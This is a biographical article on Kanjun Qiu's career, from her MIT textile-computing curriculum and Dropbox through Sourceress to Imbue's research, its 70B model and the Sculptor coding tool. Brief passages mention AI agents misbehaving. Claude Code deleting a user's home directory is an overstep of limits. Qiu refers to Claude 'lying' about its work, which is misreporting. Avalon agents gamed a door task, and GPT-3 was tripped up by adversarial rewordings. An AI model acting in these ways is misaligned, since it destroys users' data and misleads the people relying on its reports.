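# Kanjun Qiu: her career from MIT and Dropbox to Sourceress and Imbue

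## Who is Kanjun Qiu, and what did she do before she ran an AI lab?

Kanjun Qiu is an American entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Imbue, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. She studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she completed a master's thesis in 2013. She then joined the file-storage company Dropbox and became the first chief of staff to its chief executive, Drew Houston. In 2014 she met the engineer Josh Albrecht, who has been her partner in every company since. They first worked on a virtual reality headset at Ember Hardware. They then ran Sourceress, a recruiting company that went through the startup program Y Combinator in 2017 and closed in late 2020. They started their third company as Generally Intelligent and renamed it Imbue in 2023.

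A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can use to build many applications. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, taking actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Companies that work on these technologies usually depend for years on investors' money, which they raise in stages by selling shares. The seed round comes early, when a company may have little more than a team and a prototype. Series A, Series B and later rounds follow, usually for larger sums.

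Much of the public record of these years comes from Qiu or companies she ran. The fullest outside account is a 2023 Forbes profile by Konrad and Cai. The venture firm Threshold, which invested in both Sourceress and Imbue, reprints it on its website.

### MIT and *Sew Electric*

Qiu took both her degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. Konrad and Cai report that she helped pay her way through MIT by building and running high-frequency trading algorithms, programs that automatically buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, aiming for a tiny profit on each trade. According to her biography on the website of The Archive, a shared house she later co-founded, she also "arbitraged yarn from her dorm room", presumably buying it cheaply in one place and selling it for more in another.

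Qiu also worked with textiles as a master's student, when she was a research assistant in High-Low Tech, Leah Buechley's group at the MIT Media Lab. The group described her research as an attempt to teach computer science and engineering more effectively with methods from textile computing. Buechley had already created the LilyPad, a sewable version of the Arduino, a small programmable circuit board that hobbyists use to control lights, motors and sensors. Buechley designed the commercial kit with the manufacturer SparkFun Electronics, and it went on sale in 2007, according to SparkFun's *About LilyPad*.

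LilyPad parts have large conductive tabs, which the student connects by stitching from one to the next with conductive thread. The thread carries the current, as wires or solder do in an ordinary beginner's kit. The student writes a program on a computer and loads it through a USB cable onto one of the parts, a programmable board, to control the others sewn into the cloth.

The first programs are very short. The instruction digitalWrite() switches a light on or off, and delay() makes the board wait. A student who puts "on, wait, off, wait" inside a loop makes a bracelet blink and learns that a computer executes instructions in order and can repeat them. Sensors introduce conditions, such as "if someone touches this patch, play that note." Stern's *Touch Sensitive LilyPad Arduino Hoodie* introduced readers of the magazine Make to a tutorial by a user named kanjun, almost certainly Qiu. The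 hoodie has a LilyPad board, twelve small lights, a speaker and patches of iron-on conductive fabric, and it lights up and plays different notes depending on how the wearer touches the fabric. Instructables' *Soundie* explains how to make it, starting with the shopping list.

Qiu arranged projects like this into a course for middle-school and high-school students. In MIT Media Lab's *Computational Textiles Curriculum*, each project is harder than the one before and introduces new concepts, from basic control flow (which instruction runs when) and abstraction up to networking, data processing and algorithms. The projects included a game controller, a networked fabric piano, an activity monitor and a glove that recognizes gestures.

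In her master's thesis, *Developing a computational textiles curriculum to increase diversity in computer science*, Qiu (2013) argued that computer science's narrow culture attracted people of one gender and a small range of interests. Textile computing seemed like a way to bring in others, but hardly anyone had built teaching materials for it. She and her colleagues ran three workshops in 2011 and 2012 to measure the effect on students' "technological self-efficacy", roughly their confidence that they can handle technology. She concluded that the projects attracted a gender-diverse group and increased students' comfort with and interest in electronics and programming. However, there were only three workshops, and the people who designed the lessons also evaluated them. The results are encouraging about students' attitudes but provide little evidence of whether they kept programming afterward.

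That year, the conference paper *A curriculum for teaching computer science through computational textiles* (Qiu, Buechley and colleagues, 2013) presented the same work to specialists in technology for children. Buechley and Qiu's book *Sew Electric*, written with the illustrator Sonja de Boer, followed around the turn of 2014. Buechley explained in an interview, *Sew electric with Leah Buechley* (Mellis, 2014), that the book grew out of the tutorials Qiu had written for her thesis, which they and the National Center for Women and Information Technology tested with children and teachers. Its projects include a sparkling bracelet, a light-up bookmark, a fabric piano and a stuffed monster that sings when someone holds its hands.

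Buechley supported the idea with a 2010 study, in which she found that women made up about 2 percent of people who built Arduino projects, but about 65 percent of those who built with the LilyPad. The figures show who chooses sewable electronics, but not how the lessons affect people who wouldn't have chosen them.

The piano project is a good example of the book's level. The book first supplies test code for basic sensing, then code for more than one key. Readers paste in a ready-made sensing function and call it by name without having to understand how it works. Troubleshooting notes hosted by SparkFun suggest that the buzzer can go off just because the pins for two keys are touching, so a student whose piano doesn't work properly has to work out whether the fault is in the program or the stitching. For some readers, the sewing was the hard part. The blogger who wrote *making an arduino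 lilypad monster* (2021) had avoided both needlework and the Arduino's programming language until then, and gave the monster one eye instead of two after finding only one light in the kit.

The book's reach is harder to establish. *M.A.D.E. Intermediate E-Textiles Guide* (Fields, Amely and colleagues, 2019) recommended it as introductory reading for a school course, so teachers in the field knew it. The Archive's biography of Qiu says that 60 Boston middle schools taught it, but gives no source for the number.

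In an early 2025 Masters of Scale interview, *The future of AI is human-centered*, Qiu said she first tasted "the power and magic of computing" at the Media Lab and wanted to make it more accessible. She describes Imbue as another attempt to do that. Her thesis was already about who gets to program, so the connection is not just hindsight.

### Dropbox

Qiu started at Dropbox in business operations and then became Houston's first chief of staff. A chief of staff is a senior aide who runs projects and coordinates work on an executive's behalf. The job has no fixed duties, and the first person to hold it has to work out much of it alone. According to the Archive's biography, she was also a product manager and an engineer at Dropbox.

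In the October 2023 Latent Space podcast episode *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, Qiu recalled a Dropbox onboarding talk, "How to Be Effective", which she thought about a thousand people had heard. She also worked closely with Ruchi Sanghvi, the vice president of operations. On her personal site, Qiu compares what she learned at Dropbox to a business school education.

Mostly, though, her biographies describe the job through the company's growth, and their figures differ. We Work Remotely's *Sourceress*, a recruitment notice for her later company, says she scaled Dropbox from 200 to 1,200 people. Qiu wrote 300 to 1,200 when she introduced herself on the online forum Elpha, and Masters of Scale uses the same numbers. Her personal site gives 300 to 1,500. None of these sources gives dates for its figures, so they may count from different months, such as her arrival or her promotion. By any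 of these counts, the staff at least quadrupled while she was there. Some of the biographies say that she "scaled" or "grew" the company, which gives a chief of staff too much credit. Masters of Scale says that she "helped scale" it, which is easier to defend.

### Josh Albrecht, Ember Hardware and The Archive

Qiu and Albrecht met in 2014 at a conference at the University of California, Berkeley. Albrecht had been co-founder and chief technology officer of several startups, including CloudFab, which automated price quotes for 3D printing, and BitBlinder, a network for anonymous web use. He had then joined the data team at Addepar, a wealth-management company. He had also co-published machine learning papers at the University of Pittsburgh. According to Konrad and Cai, the two bonded over subjects such as what would happen to human decision-making in a world dominated by AI.

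Albrecht soon persuaded her to leave Dropbox for Ember Hardware, his virtual reality project. Ember worked on a headset with a laser raster projector, which draws an image by sweeping a laser beam line by line. Most headsets instead put a small screen in front of each eye. According to the Forbes profile, the company "never got off the ground". Qiu said on Latent Space that the technology was interesting but that virtual reality was not what she and Albrecht cared about most. It is unclear from either account how close Ember came to a working product.

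After Ember, the two spent about three months in a space that Sanghvi was opening for people between jobs. It became South Park Commons, now an established community and investor in San Francisco. Qiu said it then had no program and was a group of friends who hung out together, including the founders of the accounting startup Pilot and the people behind the chat software Zulip. Sanghvi later invested in Sourceress.

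During the same period, in 2015, Qiu, Albrecht and others set up The Archive, a shared house near Dolores Park whose residents made it important to her career. Its website lists Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Amanda Askell and Zain Shah among them. All four worked at OpenAI at some point, and Brown and Mann, who were researchers there, later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic. Some housemates co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire whom Qiu and Albrecht had met at a party given by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, became a regular visitor and later their largest backer.

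Jason Benn, a housemate, has tried to measure the house's effect. The house grew from 10 to 20 bedrooms over five years and took in about 50 residents and subletters. By his count, they included the founding teams of 14 companies, which raised $859 million, and about a dozen researchers. A third of those teams said the house had been pivotal for them. Benn describes the original ten residents as ambitious but not obviously exceptional, and takes this as evidence that surroundings can matter more than talent. Qiu's recollection somewhat weakens his argument, since she says the house's founders were "quite picky" about who moved in. A group of driven people in San Francisco at the start of an AI boom would probably have started some companies anyway.

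The network also had practical value for Qiu. When Ember ended, she and Albrecht discussed starting an AI lab, just as several housemates were joining OpenAI. They decided it was too early and chose to apply AI to recruiting, which she called "more pragmatic". OpenAI researchers invested in their recruiting company, and Christina Kim, another resident, helped lead it.

### Sourceress

The idea came from a problem they ran into at Ember. The people a startup most wants to hire usually already have jobs and don't read job ads, so someone has to find them, judge whether they would fit, and write a message persuasive enough to get a reply. A founder can do this for a handful of people, but most messages go unanswered, and each good reply takes hours of work.

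Sourceress sold the whole task of finding and contacting job candidates as a service. The company first built a machine learning model for each vacancy to identify what the customer was looking for. Its software then searched for people who matched. Sourceress sent each of them a personal introduction and connected those who were interested with the hiring manager by email.

Language models of the time could not write such messages well enough, Qiu told Latent Space, so the company employed a team of writers to customize the emails and automated as much of that work as it could. The recruitment notice on We Work Remotely fairly described the result as a "human-assisted AI platform". Qiu's interviewer credited her with building AI agents in 2016, before they were fashionable. By the definition given above, that is only partly right, because the system worked through a task in stages but people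 did the writing, one of the most delicate steps.

Sourceress claimed on its Y Combinator page that hiring managers were excited about its candidates more than 85 percent of the time. That figure measures managers' first impressions, not how many candidates were hired. On the job site Wellfound, the company also claimed that its revenue had grown tenfold in three months, but it did not give the starting figure, which could have been very small for a company a few months old.

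Sourceress joined the summer 2017 batch of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives groups of very young companies money and a few months of coaching in return for shares, then presents them to investors. Sourceress came out with a $3.5 million seed round. FinSMEs (2017) listed the venture firm Lightspeed, OpenAI researchers, Y Combinator, and the Dropbox founders Houston and Arash Ferdowsi among the backers. It also named Addepar and Dropbox, the former employers of Albrecht and Qiu, as users. Startups often sell first to people who know their founders, but such customers are weak evidence of wider demand.

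According to Qiu's personal site, Sourceress raised $13 million in total. The seed round was $3.5 million, and a later Series A that she has mentioned would explain most or all of the rest. In the transcript of her Latent Space interview, the host gives the total as $30 million. This is most likely a mishearing of "thirteen", since the transcript also misspells the company's name as "Sorceress", so her own figure is the better one to use.

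Sales reached the millions, and in December 2019 Forbes put Qiu on its 30 Under 30 list for enterprise technology. By then the business had a problem, which Qiu says they had noticed soon after the Series A. Once Sourceress filled a company's open position, the company stopped paying. Qiu agreed when her interviewer compared this to dating services, which lose users in the same way.

This gets worse as a company grows. Suppose a company loses 30 percent of its revenue every year, the rate Qiu used as her example. With $1 million of annual revenue, it needs $300,000 of new business a year to stay level, and with $10 million it needs $3 million. If it brings in the same amount of new business each year, its growth slows as revenue approaches a ceiling equal to that amount divided by the loss rate. New sales of $1.5 million a year, for example, can sustain at most $5 million of revenue. To grow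 past the ceiling, the company must sell more every year or lose fewer customers, and keeping customers was hard when the satisfied ones were those who left.

Qiu says a second difficulty shaped her later thinking. Customers had to believe that someone, or something, had properly vetted the candidates and picked them for a reason. She said Sourceress taught her a lot about making an AI product that people trust and rely on, and added that "we never really fully got there".

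Several attempts to revive growth failed. Konrad and Cai describe what Josh Stein, the investor from Threshold, called a "mature conversation" with the founders about turning to a bigger idea. Stein saw nothing wrong with Sourceress as such, but "it was clear it wasn't going to be a breakout success". Venture investors use this standard because they expect most of their companies to return little and rely on a few enormous winners to make up for them. A company that grows slowly is of limited use to them even if its customers are happy. Qiu still calls Sourceress "actually a pretty good business", and an owner without venture money might have kept it going.

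Qiu and Albrecht shut Sourceress down in late 2020 and returned about $4 million to investors, roughly 30% of the $13 million Qiu says it raised. That is more than investors get back from many failed startups, which tend to close only when the money has run out. Y Combinator's listing of Sourceress as an active company with a team of 35 is almost certainly out of date, since the same entry lists Qiu and Albrecht as "former founders" and the founders and their investor have described the closure to Forbes.

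Qiu says she and Albrecht had been thinking seriously about an AI company since late 2019 or early 2020. When they closed Sourceress, they invited its investors to roll over some of their investment into shares of the next company, Generally Intelligent, and Threshold accepted. In 2023, when the new company was valued at more than $1 billion, Stein expected it to be "a very successful investment for us", though the gain was still unrealized.

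## How did Generally Intelligent begin, and why did it become Imbue?

Qiu and Albrecht already had an AI research team working before they closed Sourceress. They had talked for years about starting a lab, but Qiu told Konrad and Cai that it had seemed "a little too crazy" to walk away from what they had built. Leaving became easier once Sourceress stopped growing fast enough.

This overlap explains why sources disagree about the lab's age. The earliest research post on its blog dates from August 2020. The post's code is in an account called "untitled-ai", so the team probably had no name yet. Imbue gives 2021 as its founding year, and so does South Park Commons' *Generally Intelligent*, a company profile on the community's job site. TechPowerUp counts from October 2022, when the lab launched publicly. The best date for the company's founding is 2021.

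### How humans and machines learn

The early profile on South Park Commons begins, "We want machines that learn the way humans do." The plan was to start with simple learning systems and work up through the milestones of human development. In Imbue's launch announcement, *Introducing Generally Intelligent*, the founders wrote that AI systems still struggled to learn from others, to extrapolate safely and to keep learning from small amounts of data. They compared building safe AI without a theory of how it works to building bridges without one. Their advisers included Celeste Kidd, a psychology professor at Berkeley, and Tim Hanson, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink.

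They also ran a podcast, *Generally Intelligent*, on which researchers discussed their published results. It continued after the lab became Imbue, and its guests in 2024 included Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, who discussed whether AI models really gain new abilities suddenly, and Ari Morcos of the data company DatologyAI.

The August 2020 post was about self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data. Several methods of the time showed a network two altered copies of one picture, such as two crops of a dog photo, and trained it to describe the copies with similar lists of numbers and to describe other pictures differently. The second requirement prevents mode collapse, in which the network gives every picture the same description, so that all the pairs match but it learns nothing. Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), a method from the AI lab DeepMind, dropped that requirement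 and still worked, which was puzzling.

The team found a likely explanation by accident. Its version of BYOL learned nothing because it lacked batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers for each image using the other images in the same batch. Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) reports how well a simple classifier sorted pictures using the network's descriptions. The classifier got 57.7 percent right when the network had batch normalization and 28.3 percent when it didn't, about the same as with a random network (28.8 percent). Another kind of normalization, which treats each image separately, also did no better than a random network.

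The team concluded that batch normalization had been comparing images all along, because it pushes the descriptions in a batch apart. This fit the team's measurements, in which descriptions of different images had a similarity of 0.9999 without batch normalization and 0.27 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical.

These were short runs of a small network. After BYOL's inventors pointed out differences from their own setup, the team found that other training techniques could also prevent collapse, though less reliably and with worse results than batch normalization. Qiu's part in this work was modest; the post thanks her and other team members for feedback.

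### Avalon

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to favor actions that earn a higher numerical reward. By 2022 such agents had matched or beaten people at Go and Atari games, but they often failed when the game changed even slightly. To measure this weakness, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, which they described in the paper *Avalon* (2022). Qiu is the last of the paper's eleven authors, a position that often goes to the head of a research group.

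Avalon is a 3D survival game. The agent has a head, a body and two hands, and it receives a low-resolution view of its surroundings. Its energy rises only when it eats, and drops when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. The reward is always the change in energy, and only the world differs from task to task. To test climbing, the software puts food where an agent can reach it only by climbing. To test bridge-building, it puts a chasm in the way. It generates a new world each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a map.

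Sixteen of the 20 tasks are basic ones, such as eating, jumping, hunting and opening doors, and involve one piece of food and at most one obstacle. The other four combine several skills. In "navigate", for example, a series of obstacles separates the agent from its food, and "survive" can include elements of every other task. In the main experiment, agents trained only on the basic tasks and then attempted all 20 in worlds they had never encountered.

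For comparison, 32 volunteers used virtual reality headsets to play the same 1,000 test worlds, for about 215 hours in total. The researchers set the average human score at 1 and the score of an agent acting at random at 0. They then tested three established learning algorithms.

| Tasks | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, ten times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 basic tasks | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.274 |
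| 4 combined tasks | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| All 20 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.228 |

The agents did best at eating, with a top score of 0.73, and all scored zero at throwing. They learned only because the software started with easy worlds and made them harder as the agents succeeded. Without that, IMPALA did no better than chance. Even good scores could be misleading, because some agents opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, without making the hand movement the task was meant to teach.

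Some results suggested transfer between tasks. Agents trained on many tasks partly learned to climb and to avoid predators, which agents trained on just one of those tasks could not do. Agents trained only on the basic tasks also did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents that had practiced them, but all the scores on combined tasks were so close to zero that this is weak evidence that the agents could combine skills.

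The researchers had not enabled most of the variation Avalon allows, including changes in the color and shape of objects, so the agents failed a fairly mild version of the test. They published the simulator, the human recordings and the code, and presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### GPT-3's ethical judgments

Albrecht and two employees, Kitanidis and Fetterman, wrote another 2022 paper without Qiu, *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*. They asked GPT-3 to label short descriptions of someone's behavior as wrong or not wrong, and gave it labeled examples that shared important words with each description. GPT-3's answers matched the dataset's labels 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the human workers they hired.

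They then made the model fail by rewording the cases. GPT-3 correctly classified a speaker's behavior as wrong when he ignored friends' warnings and drove home drunk, but not when he drove home drunk "extremely slowly and carefully". It also classified tossing a rock aside without caring about its feelings as wrong. Other people confirmed that the rewording had hardly changed the meaning or the right answer. Of the model's errors on the original cases, 59 percent were on cases that no human had got wrong. On some examples, larger versions of GPT-3 were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones.

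The paper recommended against using such models for ethical or safety decisions. It argued that a low average error rate was not enough, and that anyone who wanted to deploy a system for such decisions should have to prove that it was suitable. Because the rewordings were designed to trip the model up, the experiment shows that failures were easy to find, but not how common they would be in ordinary use.

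The argument about average scores holds up better than the examples of failure. *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a later update by Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 got most of the reworded cases right. They could not tell whether it reasoned better or whether its developers had simply trained it further on such questions.

### Money, a new name and 10,000 chips

By the time Generally Intelligent launched in October 2022, investors had put in over $20 million and committed more than $100 million in future funding, partly dependent on technical milestones. McCaleb made the largest investment. Houston, Tom Brown and Jonas Schneider, a former head of robotics at OpenAI, also invested. The founders said their backers did not expect commercial results in the medium term.

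Less than a year later, in September 2023, the lab announced a $200 million Series B at a valuation of more than $1 billion. The Astera Institute, McCaleb's nonprofit for science and technology, led the round. Nvidia, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt and Notion co-founder Simon Last also invested. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Imbue Tops $1 Billion Valuation After Funding from Nvidia* (2023) reports that the company described the sum as ten times what it had already raised. Little or none of the promised $100 million had therefore arrived by then, and it may have become part of the new round.

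Imbue later raised another $12 million from Amazon's Alexa Fund and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. AlphaGrowth, a site that tracks company funding, dates this to October 19, 2023 and gives a total of $232 million, the sum of the three amounts.

The founders announced the name Imbue together with the Series B. They said it better reflected their focus on "imbuing computers with intelligence and human values". Explaining the name to VentureBeat, Qiu said she wanted to make intelligence in computers accessible, so that "everyone can imbue intelligence" and put it to use.

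The company said its goal was still to build practical AI agents, but it had changed its method. In 2022 it had publicized its work on agents that learned to survive in simulated worlds. Now it planned to train language models optimized for reasoning, with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The founders considered poor reasoning the main obstacle to useful agents. Albrecht told VentureBeat that most of the agents they had built so far were "really bad".

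The founders began with coding agents for their own staff. Tests show fairly objectively whether a program works, and the founders believed that training on code made models reason better. At the time, they did not plan to turn these agents into products and had not settled on a business model. Qiu thought they might both sell agents directly and let others build on their models.

The roughly 10,000 H100s were for this. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip for training AI, and a cluster that size would let the company quickly try many combinations of data and model design. The founders told Konrad and Cai that the cluster had about as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. McCaleb explained the size of the investment by saying the research needed "a bunch of money, because you need GPUs".

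At the time, Imbue had about 20 employees and no product. McCaleb said he was satisfied with the valuation after seeing a demonstration of how the agents might eventually work, which the founders would not show publicly. They argued that a nonprofit could wait longer for results than a venture firm, but McCaleb still wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run.

Several prominent AI investors, speaking anonymously, told Konrad and Cai that they doubted the team had the credentials to run a serious research lab. Another investor, who knew the founders, attributed their doubts to venture capitalists' habit of collecting founders from a few prestigious backgrounds like "baseball cards", but wondered whether selling agents would set Imbue apart from richer labs for long. Qiu and Albrecht said the variety of their employees' academic training, which included AI, neuroscience and plasma physics,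 was a strength. McCaleb thought it helped "to be a little bit of an outsider".

The founders had avoided formal meetings with venture firms, so it is hard to know how closely the critics had looked at the company. Their doubts had some basis, though, because while Avalon and the BYOL post were competent research, neither showed that the team could train a very large language model.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

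In June 2024, Imbue reported in *Training a 70B model from scratch* that about a dozen employees had trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process.

Much of the work was on the hardware. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes a cluster of 511 machines with 4,088 H100 GPUs, about two-fifths of the number of GPUs announced the year before. At first, about a tenth of the machines failed to start. A design error had also split the network into eight parts that could not reach one another. The team learned to expect about 3 percent of machines to break each week and wrote software that found the faulty ones and restarted training without them.

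Another problem was choosing the settings that developers must fix before training, such as how many layers a network will have, how much text it will process and how strongly each error should change it. The best settings depend on the model's size, and testing many of them on a large model is too expensive. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023) had introduced a tool for choosing them, CARBS (Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search), in *Tune As You Scale*. Qiu is again the last author.

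CARBS records how well each training run did and how long it took. It keeps the runs that no cheaper run has matched, a group known as the Pareto frontier, and generates new combinations of settings near them. Statistical models fitted to the earlier runs then predict how each candidate will perform, what it will cost and whether it will crash. CARBS ranks the candidates by a score:

score = expected improvement × closeness × chance of success

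Expected improvement is, roughly, how much a candidate should beat the best known result at the same cost, with any shortfall counted as zero. Closeness is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest run on the frontier and σ controls how far from the frontier the search can go. Closeness equals 1 on the frontier and shrinks toward 0 farther away. CARBS suggests the candidate with the highest score, updates its predictions with the result, then repeats. It also reruns some of the best runs, in case their results were due to luck.

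Because the frontier includes runs that use little compute and runs that use a lot, researchers can see how the best value of each setting changes with compute and extend the trend to a much larger model. In an early test on ProcGen, a set of 16 games, they used CARBS to tune a standard algorithm. The tuned algorithm beat the previous best results by more than 16 percent in the same training time, or matched them in a quarter of the time.

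The team ran more than 1,800 small experiments for the language model, according to Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS*. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model as an intermediate step. The trend across these smaller runs accurately predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's performance, and the full run succeeded on the first attempt.

One filter for the training text seemed very helpful in the small experiments but made no difference in larger tests. Python code was only about as useful as ordinary web text, even though Python questions made up around 40 percent of the score, and other code barely helped. The code results fit poorly with the founders' 2023 argument that code improves reasoning, but the models were too small for the results to settle the question.

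The team evaluated the finished model on 11 public sets of multiple-choice questions, using 450,000 human judgments to help identify confusing questions. Imbue's *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* reports that the model beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Imbue had fine-tuned its model, meaning trained it further, on questions from the same sets. The other models had no such fine-tuning and had to answer without working through the problem first, which greatly reduced GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics.

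One of the model's biggest leads over GPT-4o was on the ethics dataset from the 2022 paper. Imbue attributed this to fine-tuning, which it said had taught the model where that dataset drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The result illustrates why Albrecht and his co-authors had warned against mistaking a high score for understanding.

The comparison with Meta's Llama 2 70B is much fairer, because Imbue had aimed for the same scale and fine-tuned both models in the same way. The two performed comparably. Imbue's model also came close to the newer Llama 3 70B, which Meta had trained on more than seven times as much data. A dozen people had shown that they could build a competent large model, which countered the investors' doubts, but they had not overtaken the leading labs.

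Imbue released CARBS, the cleaned questions, new test questions and many of its hardware scripts, but did not list the model itself among the releases. The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle thought the tools were more unusual than model weights. Imbue quoted him as saying on a podcast about the project, "there are plenty of weights out there. Nobody's released this." Imbue has since turned to tools that run on other companies' models, including software for managing hundreds of Anthropic's Claude agents at once.

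## What has Imbue made since 2024, and what is Qiu's position now?

The 70-billion-parameter model appears to be the last large model that Imbue has described publicly. When the company launched a coding product fifteen months later, a user on the forum Hacker News asked whether Imbue hadn't raised a huge fund to train models, and whether the product was a pivot. Albrecht, posting as thejash, replied in the *Show HN* thread that since 2023 the company had focused more on coding agents and less on training models from scratch, "because there were so many good open source models released since then".

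This is the most direct explanation either founder has given, and it is plausible because Imbue's model had not clearly beaten Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download. But Albrecht also quoted the 2023 funding announcement to argue that the goal had stayed the same. That understates the change, since Imbue planned at the time to train very large models of its own. He added that the company had trained "a bunch of our own models" since then, which may mean only the 70-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones that led up to it.

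The shift was gradual. In December 2024, NVIDIA's podcast page *Imbue's Kanjun Qiu Shares Insights on How to Build Smarter AI Agents* described Imbue as working on fine-tuning and other post-training of existing models, which costs far less than making a new one. Imbue wanted to get better at checking whether an AI system's output was correct.

Two months later, Qiu told Masters of Scale that users had struggled with general-purpose agents because they didn't know which tasks to trust them with. Sourceress had run into a similar problem. She had come to think of an agent as a layer between a person and a computer that gets things done by writing code, so Imbue was building a tool for people who could already program a little. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI* (2025), she added a political reason, her worry about who controls the agents.

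### Two discarded prototypes

Imbue had been experimenting with coding tools since GPT-4 was new. An engineer who worked on them with Albrecht describes this work in Imbue's *Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent* (2026). Their first tool, Crafty, sent several requests to the model at once, so that a programmer could start the next job instead of waiting. They also built software around the model to make up for its weaknesses, such as a system for fixing the errors that automatic code checkers flag, but newer models could soon fix those errors unaided. The engineer calls this the bitter lesson of AI: software built around a model tends to lose out to improvements in the model itself.

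With the next prototype, Blackberry, programmers planned a feature as a nested list of commits, or saved sets of code changes. They described each commit in advance, and Blackberry wrote the code. If someone edited an early commit, Blackberry revised the later ones to match. In early 2025, Qiu described a tool for working "at the feature level" that sounds a lot like Blackberry.

The team abandoned Blackberry because models could by then write their own plans and other people found the tool baffling. Programmers don't normally describe their commits before writing any code. The engineer's main regret was not asking anyone else how it felt to build software that way.

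### Sculptor

Imbue first showed Sculptor in April 2025, as a research preview for volunteer testers. At that stage it was mostly a checker that searched a project for problems such as missing tests and memory leaks. Users could send agents to fix several problems at once, and could add their own checks, either as a command to run or as a plain instruction like "make sure error messages are informative".

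The version that Imbue launched around September 30, 2025 made agents the main feature. It ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the user's computer. Agents that share a computer can overwrite each other's work, and an unrestricted agent can do serious damage. Albrecht's example was Claude Code deleting the user's home directory. Claude Code can ask permission before risky steps, but then someone has to stay and approve them.

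Sculptor instead gave each agent a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. According to Imbue's *Containers*, Sculptor copies the project into the container and creates a new branch, a separate line of changes that the user can merge into the main version later. The agent edits files, runs tests and commits its changes inside the container, leaving the user's own copy unchanged.

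The user can check the work by turning on Pairing Mode. According to Imbue's *Pairing Mode*, Sculptor sets aside any unfinished changes on the user's computer and switches the local copy to the agent's branch. The user can then run the program, or edit it in an ordinary code editor while Sculptor copies changes in both directions. Turning Pairing Mode off restores the original files. If the work is good, the user pulls the agent's branch into the project.

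Suppose one agent is fixing a login bug while another speeds up a search page, and both change the same settings file. Neither agent's edits affect the other's work. The programmer tests the login fix, pulls it into the project, and then pushes the updated project into the second agent's container. The two sets of edits to the settings file then conflict, and the programmer has to decide which lines to keep.

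Containers make agents safer to run, but a person still has to judge the results. One early tester, who knew some of the team, wrote in the *Show HN* thread that they had built most of an app with Sculptor, partly while cooking dinner, and that their work had shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Another commenter doubted that managing several agents would save any time, and an Imbue employee admitted that "the cognitive overhead is real". Imbue partly addressed this with Suggestions, a feature that looks for problems in the agents' code, including what Qiu called "times when Claude lies to you". Imbue switched it on by default that December.

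In a Decoder podcast interview, reproduced in Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025), Qiu said that Apple complicated the launch by banning Imbue when it tried to register the Mac app. Imbue needed several days and some help from contacts inside Apple to get the ban lifted.

Albrecht later wrote that Sculptor got more attention than the founders had expected, and that many people kept using it week after week "despite its complexity and bugs". He called this a "95th+ percentile outcome" for a startup, but gave no user numbers. He acknowledged that the team had added plenty of bugs along with the features. The team set aside whole weeks to make the program more stable, and one of the December fixes stopped Sculptor from crashing when Claude Code read a PDF.

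Sculptor was free at launch, but its source code was private. It is now open source under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. Imbue's current product page, *Sculptor*, calls it stable but "not finished" and says each agent now works in a Git worktree, a separate folder with its own branch. A worktree keeps the agents' edits apart but, unlike a container, does not isolate the agents from the rest of the computer. Qiu had told Hacker News users that containers set Sculptor apart from a rival, Conductor, because agents in them "won't destroy your machine". That advantage is weaker if worktrees have replaced containers, although the engineer's history from November 2026 still mentions containers.

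Dina (2026) reports in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that Meta bought Conductor in November 2026 for its Superintelligence Labs. When Sculptor launched, a commenter had predicted that Anthropic would build or buy one of these tools and that "the rest will be dead".

### "A more radical Imbue"

At the start of 2026, Albrecht told the staff that he and Qiu had become disillusioned with their company. Imbue published his account on January 30 as *A more radical Imbue*.

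He traced the trouble to early 2025, when new models and products were appearing so fast that ideas a few months old looked obsolete. The founders worried that a research company might never make anything people used. They went into what he called "fight mode", pushing everyone to focus and working late to ship Sculptor. Shipping it brought little relief, because the company then had to fix bugs, answer users and match competitors' features. People got somewhat burned out, and the company's "Fun Fridays" became less fun.

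Over the winter holiday, Albrecht and Qiu separately concluded that Imbue had begun to operate like an ordinary startup. Managers ran teams of engineers who worked through lists of planned features, and the company tracked performance metrics and sorted customer complaints. Albrecht thought these were fine things to do, but that they had crowded out the company's original purpose of giving people more control over their lives, and that its own employees had too little control over theirs.

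Under the new arrangement, employees propose projects they think will further the mission. Whoever leads an approved project makes or delegates every decision about it. The projects are smaller than Sculptor, and the teams build them in the open. Albrecht argued that AI tools had made this practical, because a few people could now ship software much faster. His more personal reason was that he and Qiu could not run the company any other way and refused to keep trying.

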